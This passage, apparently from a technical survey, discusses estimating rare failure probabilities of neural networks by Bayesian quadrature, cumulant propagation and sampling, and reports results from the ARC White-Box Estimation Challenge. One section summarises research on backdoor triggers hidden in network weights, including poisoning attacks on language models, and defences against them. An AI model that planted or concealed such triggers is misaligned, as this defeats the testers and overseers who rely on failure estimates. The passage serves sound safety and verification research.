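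The Gaussian process prior makes such a network implausible, but relying on the prior assumes an answer to the tester's question, which is whether the network contains a narrow spike. In Bayesian quadrature, the stated standard deviation equals the largest error over all functions of size at most 1, where the covariance function determines how to measure size. For the Brownian-motion prior, size depends on the average squared slope, so the 0.14 in the earlier example is also the largest error for any function whose average squared slope is at most 1. A spike of height 1 and width 10⁻⁶ has an average squared slope of 4 million, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

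Naive sampling would probably miss the trigger too, but its stated uncertainty includes that possibility. After 1,000 runs without a failure, it gives only an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure probability, which holds for both networks.

Missing the region changes the integral by only 10⁻⁶, which is negligible by numerical analysis's usual standard of absolute error. An estimator that always returns zero would meet this standard, and it also meets the matching sampling principle for rare failures. A theorem that bounds absolute error is therefore of little use for rare failures until the guaranteed error is smaller than the failure probability.

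### The curse of dimensionality

Assuming the function is smooth rules out narrow spikes, but this helps much less as the number of inputs grows. The simplest high-dimensional integration rules evaluate the function at every combination of a few points per coordinate. *Approximation methods for piecewise deterministic Markov processes and their costs* (2017) points out that even two points per coordinate would require 2¹⁰²⁴ evaluations for a function of 1,024 variables.

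Cleverer rules can't avoid the problem entirely. Nikolai Bakhvalov proved this in 1959 for functions of d variables on the unit cube whose partial derivatives up to order r are at most 1 in size. Guaranteeing an error of at most ε in the integral of such a function takes between a·ε^(−d/r) and A·ε^(−d/r) evaluations, where a and A depend on d and r but not on ε. Making the error ten times smaller therefore multiplies the number of evaluations by about 10^(d/r), compared with 100 for naive sampling, whatever d and r are.

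| Inputs | One derivative | Two derivatives | Four derivatives | Naive sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 100 | 10 | 3 | 100 |
| 6 | 10⁶ | 1,000 | 32 | 100 |
| 20 | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁰ | 10⁵ | 100 |
| 256 | 10²⁵⁶ | 10¹²⁸ | 10⁶⁴ | 100 |

The guaranteed error falls faster than the typical error of naive sampling only if the function has more than d/2 derivatives. The score of a ReLU network has kinks, so the one-derivative column is the closest match. The structural-engineering problems on which Bect and colleagues did so well involved very smooth functions of at most six inputs.

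Because Bakhvalov's constants depend on d, his result doesn't show how the number of evaluations needed for a fixed accuracy grows with the dimension. For functions with two or more derivatives, that question was open for many years, until Hinrichs and colleagues proved that at least c(1 − ε)d^(d/(2r+3)) evaluations are needed, where c depends only on r. This bound grows faster than exponentially in d.

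In 100 dimensions, their fooling function is zero within distance 1 of every evaluated point, rises with slope 1, and stays at 1 from distance 2 onwards. A ball of radius 2 has a volume of only 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 1 for the unit cube, so after a million evaluations the function still equals 1 on at least 99.97% of the cube. This function and its negative are both zero at all million points, although their averages are nearly 1 and nearly −1. Averaging the function over small neighbourhoods gives a version with more derivatives that is still zero at the evaluated points.

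Hinrichs, Novak and colleagues (2013) proved in *The Curse of Dimensionality for Numerical Integration of Smooth Functions II* that the curse holds even for infinitely differentiable functions if the bounds on successive derivatives are large enough. Novak and Sevim (2026), in *Optimal Quadrature and the Curse of Dimensionality for a Veronese Class*, found the exact answer for a much narrower class, which contains only sums of products of sines and cosines with all mixed derivatives at most 1. For a function with d inputs, using about 1.105ᵈ evaluations only halves the error that a tester would have with none. That is about 23,000 evaluations for 100 inputs, 10¹¹ for 256 and 10⁴³ for 1,000.

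These results limit how narrow a Gaussian process's interval can be, because its standard deviation can't be smaller than the best possible worst-case error for functions of the size its prior allows. If the prior allows functions as irregular as the ones in these results, the interval will hardly shrink however the tester chooses the inputs. A smoother prior narrows the interval only because the tester has assumed that the function is smooth.

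The lower bounds apply only to deterministic algorithms, and *A gentle introduction to approximating high-dimensional integrals with lattice rules* (2026) notes that randomised ones can do better under a suitable measure of error. The bounds also concern the worst function in a class, and that class may treat all inputs as equally important. *Generalized Discrepancy of Random Points* (2025) explains that if later coordinates matter less and less, some evenly spread point sets have error bounds that don't depend on the dimension.

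The outputs of many networks may depend mainly on a few directions in the input space. But a tester who uses ordinary inputs to learn which directions matter could discard the ones that matter for a rare failure. For instance, a trigger phrase may have almost no effect on the score until it is complete.

### The jump between success and failure

Theorems that assume smoothness don't apply directly to a failure indicator, which jumps from 0 to 1. Hinrichs and colleagues note that for functions known only to be continuous and at most 1 in absolute value, no finite number of evaluations can guarantee an error below 1, the error with no evaluations. Allowing jumps doesn't make the problem easier.

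A tester who knows that the boundary between success and failure is fairly flat can do better than naive sampling by dividing the unit cube into N equal cells and evaluating one point in each. Errors come only from the roughly N^((d−1)/d) cells that the boundary crosses. Each cell has volume 1/N, so the worst-case error is about N^(−1/d). If the point in each cell is chosen at random, the errors partly cancel, and the typical error is about N^(−1/2 − 1/(2d)). Reducing the typical error tenfold then takes 10 times as many evaluations with one input, about 52 times as many with six, and about 98 times as many with 256, almost the same as the 100 times needed with naive sampling. A smoother covariance function doesn't change this, because the error comes from the jump at the boundary.

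Modelling the score avoids the jump. If the surrogate's score is wrong by a small amount e near the threshold, the estimated failure probability changes by about e times the score's probability density there. For a standard normal score with a threshold of 4, an error of 0.01 changes the failure probability by about 4%. With a threshold of 6, the change is about 6%, although failures are 30,000 times rarer. The required accuracy therefore hardly increases as failures get rarer, which is a strong argument for modelling the score. However, the surrogate still has to be that accurate near the threshold, where random inputs almost never fall. A sharp trigger can also make the score jump.

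Another remedy is to replace the jump with a gradual rise. *Approximation methods for piecewise deterministic Markov processes and their costs* explains that a smoother integrand is easier to integrate, but the smoothing adds its own error. For rare failures that error can be very large. In the standard normal example, replacing the jump with a normal distribution function centred on the threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.5, raises the computed failure probability by a factor of 5.5 at a threshold of 4 and by a factor of 41 at a threshold of 6, because many more inputs lie just below the threshold than above it.

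Ott and colleagues mention a third option, a prior based on regression trees, which can represent sharp jumps. It may describe a known boundary better than a Gaussian process, but it can't locate a jump that no evaluation has revealed.

### A prior that is too smooth

Testers rarely know how smooth a network's score is, so they may choose a covariance function that assumes too many derivatives. Kanagawa, Sriperumbudur and Fukumizu (2016) proved in *Convergence guarantees for kernel-based quadrature rules in misspecified settings* that the estimate can still converge to the right answer, at a rate that depends on the score's true smoothness. The tester doesn't need to know that smoothness.

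*Convergence Analysis of Deterministic Kernel-Based Quadrature Rules in Misspecified Settings* (Kanagawa, 2017) gives two conditions, either of which is enough for convergence. The first is that the sum of the absolute values of the quadrature weights stays bounded or grows slowly, and the second is that the smallest distance between evaluation points doesn't shrink too quickly. If the points are well separated and the function satisfies a slightly stronger assumption, Bayesian quadrature can achieve the best possible convergence rate for the function's true smoothness.

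Closely spaced evaluations can produce large weights, which amplify small departures from the assumed model. Suppose a tester assumes that a function on the interval from 0 to 1 is a straight line and evaluates it at 0 and 0.01. The estimated average is 50f(0.01) − 49f(0). If the function departs from the line by 0.01 in opposite directions at the two points, the estimate changes by 0.99. With evaluations at 0 and 1, both weights are one half, and departures of this size change the estimate by at most 0.01.

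The spacing condition can be hard to satisfy when estimating rare failures, because algorithms such as stepwise uncertainty reduction concentrate their evaluations near the predicted boundary, which can put points very close together. The 2017 result also covers only priors that assume a finite number of derivatives, which excludes the infinitely smooth Gaussian covariance function for which O'Hagan found a closed form.

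Even when the estimate converges, its stated uncertainty can be wrong. With N evenly spread points, a prior that assumes the function has s derivatives gives a standard deviation that shrinks roughly like N^(−s/d). If the function has only r derivatives, the worst-case error shrinks like N^(−r/d). In one dimension, with s = 2 and r = 1, the ratio of error to standard deviation can grow in proportion to N. Ten times as many evaluations would then reduce the error by a factor of ten but the standard deviation by a factor of a hundred. Refitting the prior's scale to the data increases the standard deviation and may correct much of this, but earlier examples showed that it doesn't make the tail reliable.

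### Nearly singular matrices

Closely spaced points also cause numerical problems. Conditioning a Gaussian process involves inverting the covariance matrix K. If two points nearly coincide, their rows in K are nearly identical, so K is nearly singular and small rounding errors can cause large errors in the result.

Smooth priors make the ill-conditioning of the covariance matrix K much worse. With the Gaussian covariance function exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance in length scales, five equally spaced points a hundredth of a length scale apart give a K whose smallest eigenvalue is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. This is smaller than the rounding errors of about 10⁻¹⁶ in standard double-precision arithmetic, so the computed inverse may be meaningless.

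Rounding error can create false certainty. The posterior variance is the difference between two numbers that are almost equal near evaluated points, so rounding can make it negative. A program might then replace the negative variance with zero. Suppose an input's predicted score is 0.03 below the threshold and the correct standard deviation is 0.01. The input's failure probability is 0.13%, but with a variance of zero the program would compute it as zero.

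The usual repair is to add a small number, often called jitter, to every diagonal entry of K. This is equivalent to assuming that each score contains a little random noise. It does little harm when the score is smooth. With jitter of 10⁻⁶ and a prior variance of 1, the standard deviation at an isolated evaluated point becomes 0.001 instead of zero.

If the score changes suddenly, jitter can hide a failure that the tester has already observed. Suppose two inputs are a ten-thousandth of a length scale apart, with scores of 0 and 5 and a failure threshold of 4. Such a change is almost impossible under the prior, so with jitter the surrogate fits it as noise. The posterior mean is about 2.5 at both inputs, with a standard deviation of about 0.0007. The surrogate therefore assigns a failure probability of practically zero to the input that failed. Without jitter, the surrogate would match both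 scores but have an enormous slope between them, which could ruin its predictions nearby.

The tester can detect these problems. The condition number of K (the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest) measures how strongly K can amplify rounding errors, and comparing the fitted scores with the observed ones would expose the hidden failure. Random inputs to a large network are also unlikely to nearly coincide, since two standard normal inputs with 256 coordinates are typically about 23 apart. The problems arise mainly in adaptive searches that return repeatedly to the same stretch of boundary.

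### How far the weights help

The fooling-function argument doesn't apply to algorithms that read a network's weights. Two networks with the same architecture that give different outputs on even one input must have different weights, so such an algorithm gets different data from each. Cumulant propagation reads the weights, and its error guarantees hold on average over random networks rather than in the worst case, so its success with 256 inputs doesn't conflict with the lower bounds.

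But an integral can be hard to compute even when the function is completely described. *Notes on space complexity of integration of computable real functions* (Yakhontov, 2014) states a theorem by Ker-I Ko about functions f of one variable for which a computer can calculate n binary digits of f(x) in time polynomial in n. If the integral of every such function could also be calculated to n binary digits in time polynomial in n, then every counting problem in the class #P could be solved in polynomial time. This class includes counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are quick to check, and computer scientists generally doubt that such counting can always be fast. The theorem holds even if only infinitely differentiable functions are considered.

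Ko's theorem concerns high precision, which rare failures require because distinguishing a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ from zero takes about 30 binary digits. The theorem doesn't cover analytic functions, which equal their Taylor series near every point. Such a function can't be exactly zero on one interval and nonzero on another, so there are fewer ways for a failure to go undetected. This helps explain why integration usually works well in practice. *Representations and evaluation strategies for feasibly approximable functions* (2017) notes that representing functions by polynomials makes integration easier, but that polynomials can't efficiently approximate every function that is easy to compute.

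In many dimensions, even polynomials can be hard to integrate. Fu (2010), in *Multivariate Polynomial Integration and Derivative Are Polynomial Time Inapproximable Unless P=NP*, considers products of factors that are each a sum of one-variable polynomials of degree at most two. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the integral of every such product to within any factor, however large. Such an approximation would have to distinguish an integral of zero from one that is positive but arbitrarily small.

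*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for neural networks. Counting the inputs that violate a safety property is #P-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem in #P, even with the full network available. In the proof, each solution to a logic puzzle corresponds to one unsafe input.

They also give an exact algorithm, which uses a verification program to check whether a region of the input space contains unsafe inputs and whether it contains safe ones. If it contains both, the algorithm splits the region in half and repeats the check on each half. For one tiny network with two input variables, it found 8,951 unsafe inputs among 10,201. However, the method quickly becomes infeasible even for moderately large networks.

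The approximate version, CountingProVe, repeatedly splits the region and keeps a random half until the remaining region is small enough to count the unsafe inputs exactly. It then scales the count back up and reduces it by a safety factor. The lowest result from several repetitions is, with high probability, a lower bound on the share of unsafe inputs. This bound can show that a network is unsafe, but certifying that it is safe requires an upper bound. The algorithm also decides where to split by sampling unsafe inputs, which are difficult to find when they are very rare.

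Algorithms that use the weights can also lose information between layers. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a network's first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input and passes on both the answer and the input. The second layer computes the function again and outputs 1 if the two answers agree, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time may treat the answers as independent coin flips and estimate the probability of outputting 1 as one half. The center concludes that an estimator needs to consider all the layers together.

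The center accepts that accurate estimates are infeasible in general, and considers a network that fails whenever its input solves a particular logic puzzle with many clauses, each satisfied by 7/8 of random inputs. With 100 clauses, treating them as independent gives a failure probability of (7/8)¹⁰⁰, or 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. This is the correct average over randomly chosen puzzles, but it could be far too low if training selected a puzzle with unusually many solutions. The center hopes that an explanation built alongside training would capture whatever information guided that selection.

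The center describes a class of functions on N inputs in which half the functions never fail, half fail on exactly one input, and nobody can efficiently tell which is which. A reasonable estimate of the failure probability is 1/(2N), although the true value is either 0 or 1/N. Probabilistic numerics can represent this with a posterior that puts probability one half on each value. That posterior would be calibrated over the class, but it wouldn't identify the functions that fail.

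### Triggers that the weights conceal

The hard cases so far could arise by accident, but an attacker can also create hard cases deliberately. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can in some settings hide a trigger that no efficient test can detect, even with full access to the weights. An efficient estimator that reliably assigned a higher failure probability to the altered model than to an unaltered one would detect the trigger, so no such estimator can exist in those settings.

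The proofs for testers with full access to the weights cover only networks with one hidden layer. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to a class of deep networks whose first layer is random and stays fixed during training. In these networks, the altered weights are statistically so close to unaltered ones that no test of the weights can reliably tell them apart, even with unlimited computing power. The hidden trigger lets the trainer find very different inputs that produce unusually similar outputs.

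Honestly trained networks in this class also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently, whereas the malicious trainer knows where they are in its own network. A failure probability computed for ordinary inputs might therefore be almost the same for both networks, and correct for both. The danger is that the malicious trainer can change the input distribution after the test.

Recognising a trigger when it appears can be easier than finding it in advance. In *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study a game in which an attacker changes a function's output on a randomly chosen trigger and on at most a share ε of all inputs. A defender then receives one input and must decide whether it is the trigger. The defender predicts the function's value on this input from its values on random inputs, repeats this with fresh samples, and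 raises an alarm if most predictions differ from the actual output.

Rarer triggers make this defence more reliable, because the random samples are less likely to include altered values. With unlimited computing, the defender's chance of error is at most about ε times the VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. With limited computing, defence is possible for any efficiently learnable class of functions but, under cryptographic assumptions, impossible for polynomial-size circuits in general. Where the defence works, a tester could block rare failures without knowing how often they occur.

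How the trigger got into the network also matters. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. Such an attack works only if ordinary training learns the trigger rule from those examples. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule, so a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker to install. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was learnable, and neither did better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

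This rules out the most worrying kind of hidden trigger for one common type of attack. But the defender needs representative inputs that activate the trigger, and the weights don't provide them. Kaneko notes that an attacker can make these inputs hard to obtain by keeping triggers sparse, and a tester who had enough such inputs would already know that the network fails.

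## What does each approach cost?

Each method uses compute to run the network, to do other calculations, or both. Naive sampling uses almost all of its compute on running the network, while cumulant propagation never runs it. We can compare them by converting their total compute into an equivalent number of network runs. One run of a fully connected network with L layers of n neurons takes about 2n²L FLOPs, because each layer multiplies a list of n numbers by an n × n matrix.

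### The same accuracy, priced in runs

A natural target is to estimate a failure probability of 2 × 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 30%, as in the rare-event test in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. The splitting figure below uses the earlier formula for levels with a conditional probability of 0.1.

| Method | Cost in runs | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
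| Naive sampling | 5.6 million | Exact formula |
| Cumulant propagation, K = 3 | 5,700 | Measured on random networks with 256 inputs and four hidden layers |
| Multilevel splitting | 3,300 | Ideal case, with independent inputs at every level |

So cumulant propagation, despite its thousandfold advantage over naive sampling, may have no advantage over steered sampling. The ranking in that test didn't include splitting. Real splitting needs more runs than the ideal case, because each move of a copied input takes a run to check. With ten moves per copy, splitting would need around 33,000 runs, several times the compute of cumulant propagation.

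A tester can reduce the error of splitting from 30% to 10% by using nine times as many runs. Repeating cumulant propagation gives the same answer each time. Improving that answer requires tracking higher cumulants, and the computation needed grows quickly.

Bect and colleagues' Gaussian-process method needed only about 60 evaluations to estimate a much smaller probability with 10% error, but the function it was tested on was smooth and had two inputs. Those evaluations are only part of the computation such a method requires.

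### What the covariance matrix costs

With N evaluations, the covariance matrix K takes 8N² bytes of memory in double precision. Cholesky factorisation, the standard way to solve the linear system, takes about N³/3 FLOPs.

Whether that is a lot depends on how much compute each run takes. The last two columns of this table show the compute needed for N runs of two networks. The small one is 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The large one is a language model with 8 billion parameters reading a 30-token prompt. The figures for the large network assume the usual rate of about two FLOPs per parameter per token.

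| Evaluations | Memory for K | FLOPs to factorise K | FLOPs to run the small network | FLOPs to run the language model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 8 MB | 3 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10⁹ | 5 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10,000 | 800 MB | 3 × 10¹¹ | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100,000 | 80 GB | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 4 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1,000,000 | 8 TB | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10¹² | 5 × 10¹⁷ |

For the small network, factorising K takes more compute than the runs once there are about 3,500 evaluations. The compute for 65,000 runs would cover only about 8,900 if the tester also had to factorise K. For the language model, the runs take more compute than the factorisation up to about 1.2 million evaluations. The cubic growth in compute, which is the usual complaint about Gaussian processes, hardly matters for large models, where memory runs out first.

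Adaptive methods need more compute because they refit their model as they go. Refitting from scratch after each of N evaluations takes about N⁴/12 FLOPs in total. For 10,000 evaluations, that is 8 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, or about 1,700 extra runs of the language model, which is tolerable compared with the 10,000 runs already needed.

Bect and colleagues report that their algorithm spent about two minutes on its own calculations, whereas ordinary subset simulation needed about 68,000 evaluations for similar accuracy. By these figures, the two methods take the same time when each evaluation takes a little under two milliseconds, and subset simulation is faster when evaluations take less time than that.

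Slow evaluations are therefore one condition for using a Gaussian process, and a language model meets it. The other is a low-dimensional input, because the number of evaluations needed can grow very rapidly with the number of dimensions. The matrix for 100,000 prompts is computationally manageable, but 100,000 points are still very sparse in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### Fast Bayesian cubature

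The tester can avoid the cubic running time by choosing points and a covariance function that suit each other. Suppose four points are equally spaced on the interval from 0 to 1, and the ends of the interval are joined to make a circle. Suppose also that the covariance depends only on the distance around the circle, and is 1 for a point with itself, 0.5 for neighbours and 0.2 for opposite points. The first row of K is then (1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.5), and every other row is the same numbers shifted along. A Fourier transform reduces any matrix of this kind to a short list of numbers, here 2.2, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.8, and solving the system becomes division by those numbers.

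With N points, this takes on the order of N log N operations. For 100,000 evaluations, it takes roughly 10 million FLOPs instead of 3 × 10¹⁴ and stores one 0.8 MB row instead of an 80 GB matrix. In many dimensions, lattice rules (evenly spread point sets with a repeating pattern) give K the same structure. For Sobol points, which are also evenly spread, a Walsh–Hadamard transform replaces the Fourier transform. Sorokin's 2025 thesis covers fast Gaussian-process regression of this type.

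The same symmetry gives every point equal weight, because every row of K has the same sum and every point has the same covariance with the integral. The posterior mean is therefore the average of the values, shrunk slightly towards the prior mean, and is nearly the same as the quasi-Monte Carlo estimate. The Gaussian process adds an error estimate, which an algorithm can use to decide when to stop.

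Fast Bayesian cubature is much better suited to averages than to rare failures, because its points have to be evenly spread and fixed in advance. If the failure probability is 10⁻⁶, then 100,000 evenly spread points contain 0.1 failing inputs on average. Bect and colleagues succeeded by concentrating their evaluations near the boundary between success and failure, but doing that here would destroy the pattern in K.

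### A contest on equal budgets

The best direct trial of the rival approaches, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, also targeted averages. The Alignment Research Center ran it in 2026 with AIcrowd, a platform for machine-learning contests, and offered about $150,000 in prizes. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* allowed any method, including sampling, but predicted that the best algorithms would be mechanistic.

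Each entry was a program that received the weights of a random ReLU network and returned every neuron's average activation over standard normal inputs. According to AIcrowd, only the last layer counted towards the ranking. The grader compared the answers with averages from a very large number of runs, around a billion by participants' reckoning, and calculated

score = mean squared error × share of the FLOP budget used,

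with lower scores being better. The share had a floor, so that a cheap but inaccurate program couldn't win. AIcrowd's page from June put the floor at 0.5, while participants later reported 0.1. A program that exceeded the budget on a network received the score for answering zero everywhere.

Under this formula, running a sampler longer does not change its score above the floor, because doubling the number of runs halves the squared error but doubles the share of the budget used. To improve the score, an entrant had to get more accuracy out of each FLOP.

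The shapes and budgets come from AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) and *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). The last column divides the budget by the amount one run uses.

| Round | Width | Layers | FLOP budget per network | Equivalent in runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10¹⁰ | 65,000 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | 65,000 |
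| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | 65,500 |

### Phase 1: sampling and cubature lead

AIcrowd acknowledged that the best methods in Phase 1 were mostly variations on sampling. The fullest account of the entries is *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's survey of the published write-ups. The figures below are public-leaderboard results as participants reported them.

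| Phase 1 entry | Mean squared error | Share of budget | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ednacob, method unpublished | 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 51% | 1.8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Team Puffi, cubature with an analytic correction | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 48% | 9.1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| skye_nygaard, cubature | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 64% | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Team SOX, structured sampling | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 71% | 1.55 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Plain sampling, for reference | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 100% | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
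| Team Puffi, cumulant method | 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 62% | 1.65 × 10⁻⁶ |

The entry in the first row took the lead after a final rescore removed two entries whose far better scores no published technique could explain. Nobody outside its team knows how it works, so Phase 1 shows only that sampling and cubature led among the methods people described.

Team SOX's sampler used the weights to reduce computation. *A technique census of Phase 1*, the first version of jamesrahenry's survey, explains that a quick calculation sorts the neurons into three groups. The program drops neurons whose input is nearly always negative, because they nearly always output zero. It treats neurons whose input is nearly always positive as linear functions, which it can handle exactly. It then needs samples only for the remaining neurons, which switch on and off.

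Team Puffi entered a mechanistic method and a mixed one, and says in *Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* that the mechanistic one did not "do great". It tracked cumulants up to third order and compressed the fourth-order ones into a few numbers per layer. According to jamesrahenry's survey, the method had 77% less error than ordinary third-order propagation. It also had half the error of the full fourth-order version, which would have needed about a hundred times the whole budget. Even so, its error was 7.9 times that of the cubature rule on the same networks.

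To correct the cubature, the mixed entry calculated the average activations at layer 9, where the calculation is still accurate, and compared them with the cubature's averages there. The difference indicates in what way the chosen points are unrepresentative, and the program used it to predict and subtract part of the error at the last layer. This reduced the final squared error by about 18%.

### How the cubature rule works

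The contest's networks have no bias terms, so doubling the input doubles the output. A standard normal input's length is independent of its direction, so the average output is the average length, about 15.98 in 256 dimensions, times the average output over all directions at length 1. An estimator can therefore use its whole compute budget to sample directions.

The rule spreads those directions out as evenly as possible. In two dimensions, for example, the average of x⁴ around the unit circle is 0.375, where x is the horizontal coordinate. The four directions along the axes give 1, 1, 0 and 0, which average 0.5, and the four diagonal directions each give 0.25. Together, the eight directions average exactly 0.375, because the diagonals lie as far as possible from the axes and the two errors cancel.

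In 256 dimensions, the same idea works with 129 sets of axes instead of two. Any two directions from different sets are nearly at right angles, with a cosine of 1/16 or −1/16. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) builds the sets from Kerdock codes, which were designed to correct transmission errors. With 256 axes per set and both directions along each axis, there are 66,048 directions. Averaging over them is exact for every polynomial of degree five or less. Some error remains for a ReLU network because it isn't a polynomial. No two directions are close together, which avoids the redundant evaluations O'Hagan complained about.

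The rule chooses points without using the weights. Its score was 4.2 times better than plain sampling's because its squared error was 2.7 times smaller and the program used less compute. Strassen–Winograd matrix multiplication, which gives the exact product with fewer multiplications, cut the compute from 99% of the budget to 64%. Similar arithmetic tricks helped nearly every strong entry, so the scores partly reflect how efficiently the programs were engineered.

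Bayesian quadrature under the prior given by infinitely wide random networks produces the same estimate that skye_nygaard submitted, apart from slight shrinkage. Under this prior, the covariance between two inputs of a fixed length depends only on the angle between them. The covariance matrix for 66,048 points would take 35 GB to store, but its entries have only five different values, because every direction meets the others at the same five angles, in the same proportions. All rows therefore have the same sum, so Bayesian quadrature gives every point the same weight, as fast Bayesian cubature does.

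This prior also predicts the error well. jamesrahenry reports that another participant, kaileh57, calculated that the rule should have a mean squared error of 2.43 × 10⁻⁷ on such networks. skye_nygaard's graded error was 2.42 × 10⁻⁷, and kaileh57's own build, which had some further changes, had an error 14% below the prediction. kaileh57 also proved that for this covariance function, no fixed set of the same number of points with non-negative weights can have an error measure more than 0.023% lower. So where the prior fits the problem, Bayesian quadrature gives a nearly optimal rule and an accurate error estimate.

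### Why Phase 2 reversed the result

For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks four times wider and half as deep to help cumulant methods, and the change worked. 504aldo's *Everything we tried* describes a third-order cumulant method that ranked about tenth on the public leaderboard. It had a mean squared error of 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ and used a quarter of the budget, for a score of 5.4 × 10⁻⁹. Plain sampling scored about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, so 504aldo reports a roughly 200-fold advantage. The method's error was about 56 times lower, and the rest of the advantage came from using less of the budget.

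Comparing the cumulant method with plain sampling slightly overstates its advantage. In Phase 1, Team Puffi's mixed entry scored about seven times better than plain sampling. If that gain carried over to the new shape, the cumulant method would still be ahead of the mixed approach by a factor of about 30.

Width and depth explain the reversal well. The error bound that Wu, Lecomte and colleagues conjecture is proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L/n is the ratio of depth to width. This ratio fell from 32/256 (1/8) in Phase 1 to 16/1,024 (1/64) in Phase 2, so the conjectured bound falls 64-fold for K = 2 and 512-fold for K = 3, while the budget still allows about 65,000 runs.

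The participants' measurements roughly agree. For covariance propagation (K = 2), the Phase 1 write-up *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* gives an error of 8.4 × 10⁻⁵, and 504aldo's Phase 2 error is 3.9 × 10⁻⁶, about 21 times lower. For K = 3, Team Puffi's results imply an error of about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ in Phase 1, and 504aldo's first third-order version had an error of 4.5 × 10⁻⁸, about 270 times lower. Team Puffi also measured how fast the error grows with depth and found exponents of 2.7 for K = 3 and 4.1 for K = 4, close to the conjectured 3 and 4.

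Estimates become less accurate with depth because each layer's small error carries over to the next. One Phase 1 participant found that an error in the calculated means passes through a layer at about its original size, so the errors from 32 layers accumulate. Tracking means and covariances more accurately can't fix this. When another participant, keenanpepper, supplied the exact values at every layer, the last step of the calculation still left a squared error of 8.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is worse than plain sampling with the full budget.

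The compute budget also matters. jamesrahenry compared covariance propagation with sampling at equal compute over a grid of shapes. Sampling became more accurate than covariance propagation at fewer than 24 layers when the width was 64, at around 32 layers when it was 256, and at 48 or more when it was 1,024. The two methods tied on the Phase 1 shape, unlike in the contest, because covariance propagation uses so little compute at width 256 that sampling was limited to about 512 runs. Participants put the variance of a single run at about 0.04, so 512 runs have a squared error of 7.9 × 10⁻⁵, almost the same as covariance propagation's 8.4 × 10⁻⁵. With 65,000 runs, sampling's error is more than a hundred times smaller, while covariance propagation's is unchanged.

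Third-order propagation, by contrast, exceeds the compute budget as published. 504aldo estimates that at the Phase 2 shape the algorithm needs 3.7 times the budget, equivalent to about 240,000 runs. The full set of third cumulants has 1,024³ entries, about a billion, so the algorithm stores it in factors, with one group for each layer where a ReLU made the activations less Gaussian. It has to carry all the earlier groups forward through later layers. 504aldo reduced the compute to a quarter of the budget by rearranging the algebra, compressing the older groups, and using Strassen–Winograd multiplication. Dropping the older groups would have saved about another 40%, but made the error at least six times larger.

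In one of 504aldo's improvements, the program approximates most fourth cumulants as a multiple of the covariances, because tracking them took too much computation. Each layer has one multiplier, fitted to eight public networks. This halved the error with almost no extra computation. The multipliers suit random networks of this shape, and there is no reason to expect them to suit other networks.

The leaders did better still, with errors of 1.7 to 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ on 10 September using about 15% of the budget. 504aldo couldn't work out how they did it.

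The approaches can also be combined. *Complementary errors beat either branch*, a write-up of a modest Phase 2 entry, blends covariance propagation and sampling with weights of 0.75 and 0.25. The two methods' errors had a correlation of only 0.04, and the blend lowered the score by 25%, as theory predicts for uncorrelated errors when one method's squared error is three times the other's.

Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and the date for announcing the winners is 15 November, according to a participant's forum post. The scores above are from the public leaderboard. The final ranking depends on a new set of networks, which guards against programs tuned to the public ones.

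All of these scores are for average activations, and the methods would not transfer equally well to rare events. The cubature rule uses 66,048 equally weighted directions at a single length, so it can't give a failure probability between zero and 1.5 × 10⁻⁵. A tester could calculate the exact chance, for each direction, that the input is long enough to fail. But lengths in 256 dimensions vary by only about 4%, so this would help only slightly with rarer failures. Cumulant propagation produces tail estimates, and a more accurate third cumulant should improve them, though contestants had no reason to test this.

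### A general speedup that doesn't exist

A 200-fold gain on wide random networks may not carry over to other cases. The Alignment Research Center's matching sampling principle guarantees only that some mechanistic estimator does as well as sampling. For about six months in 2026, the center tried to prove that one always does strictly better. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 4 December 2026) reports that this holds for several problems but not in general.

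Cumulative squared error is, roughly, the sum of a method's squared errors as its budget grows. After t runs, sampling has a squared error proportional to 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … reaches about 14 after a million runs and 21 after a billion, and it grows without bound, so sampling has infinite cumulative squared error. The total is finite only if the squared error falls slightly faster than 1/t, which corresponds to a speedup that grows like the logarithm of the budget.

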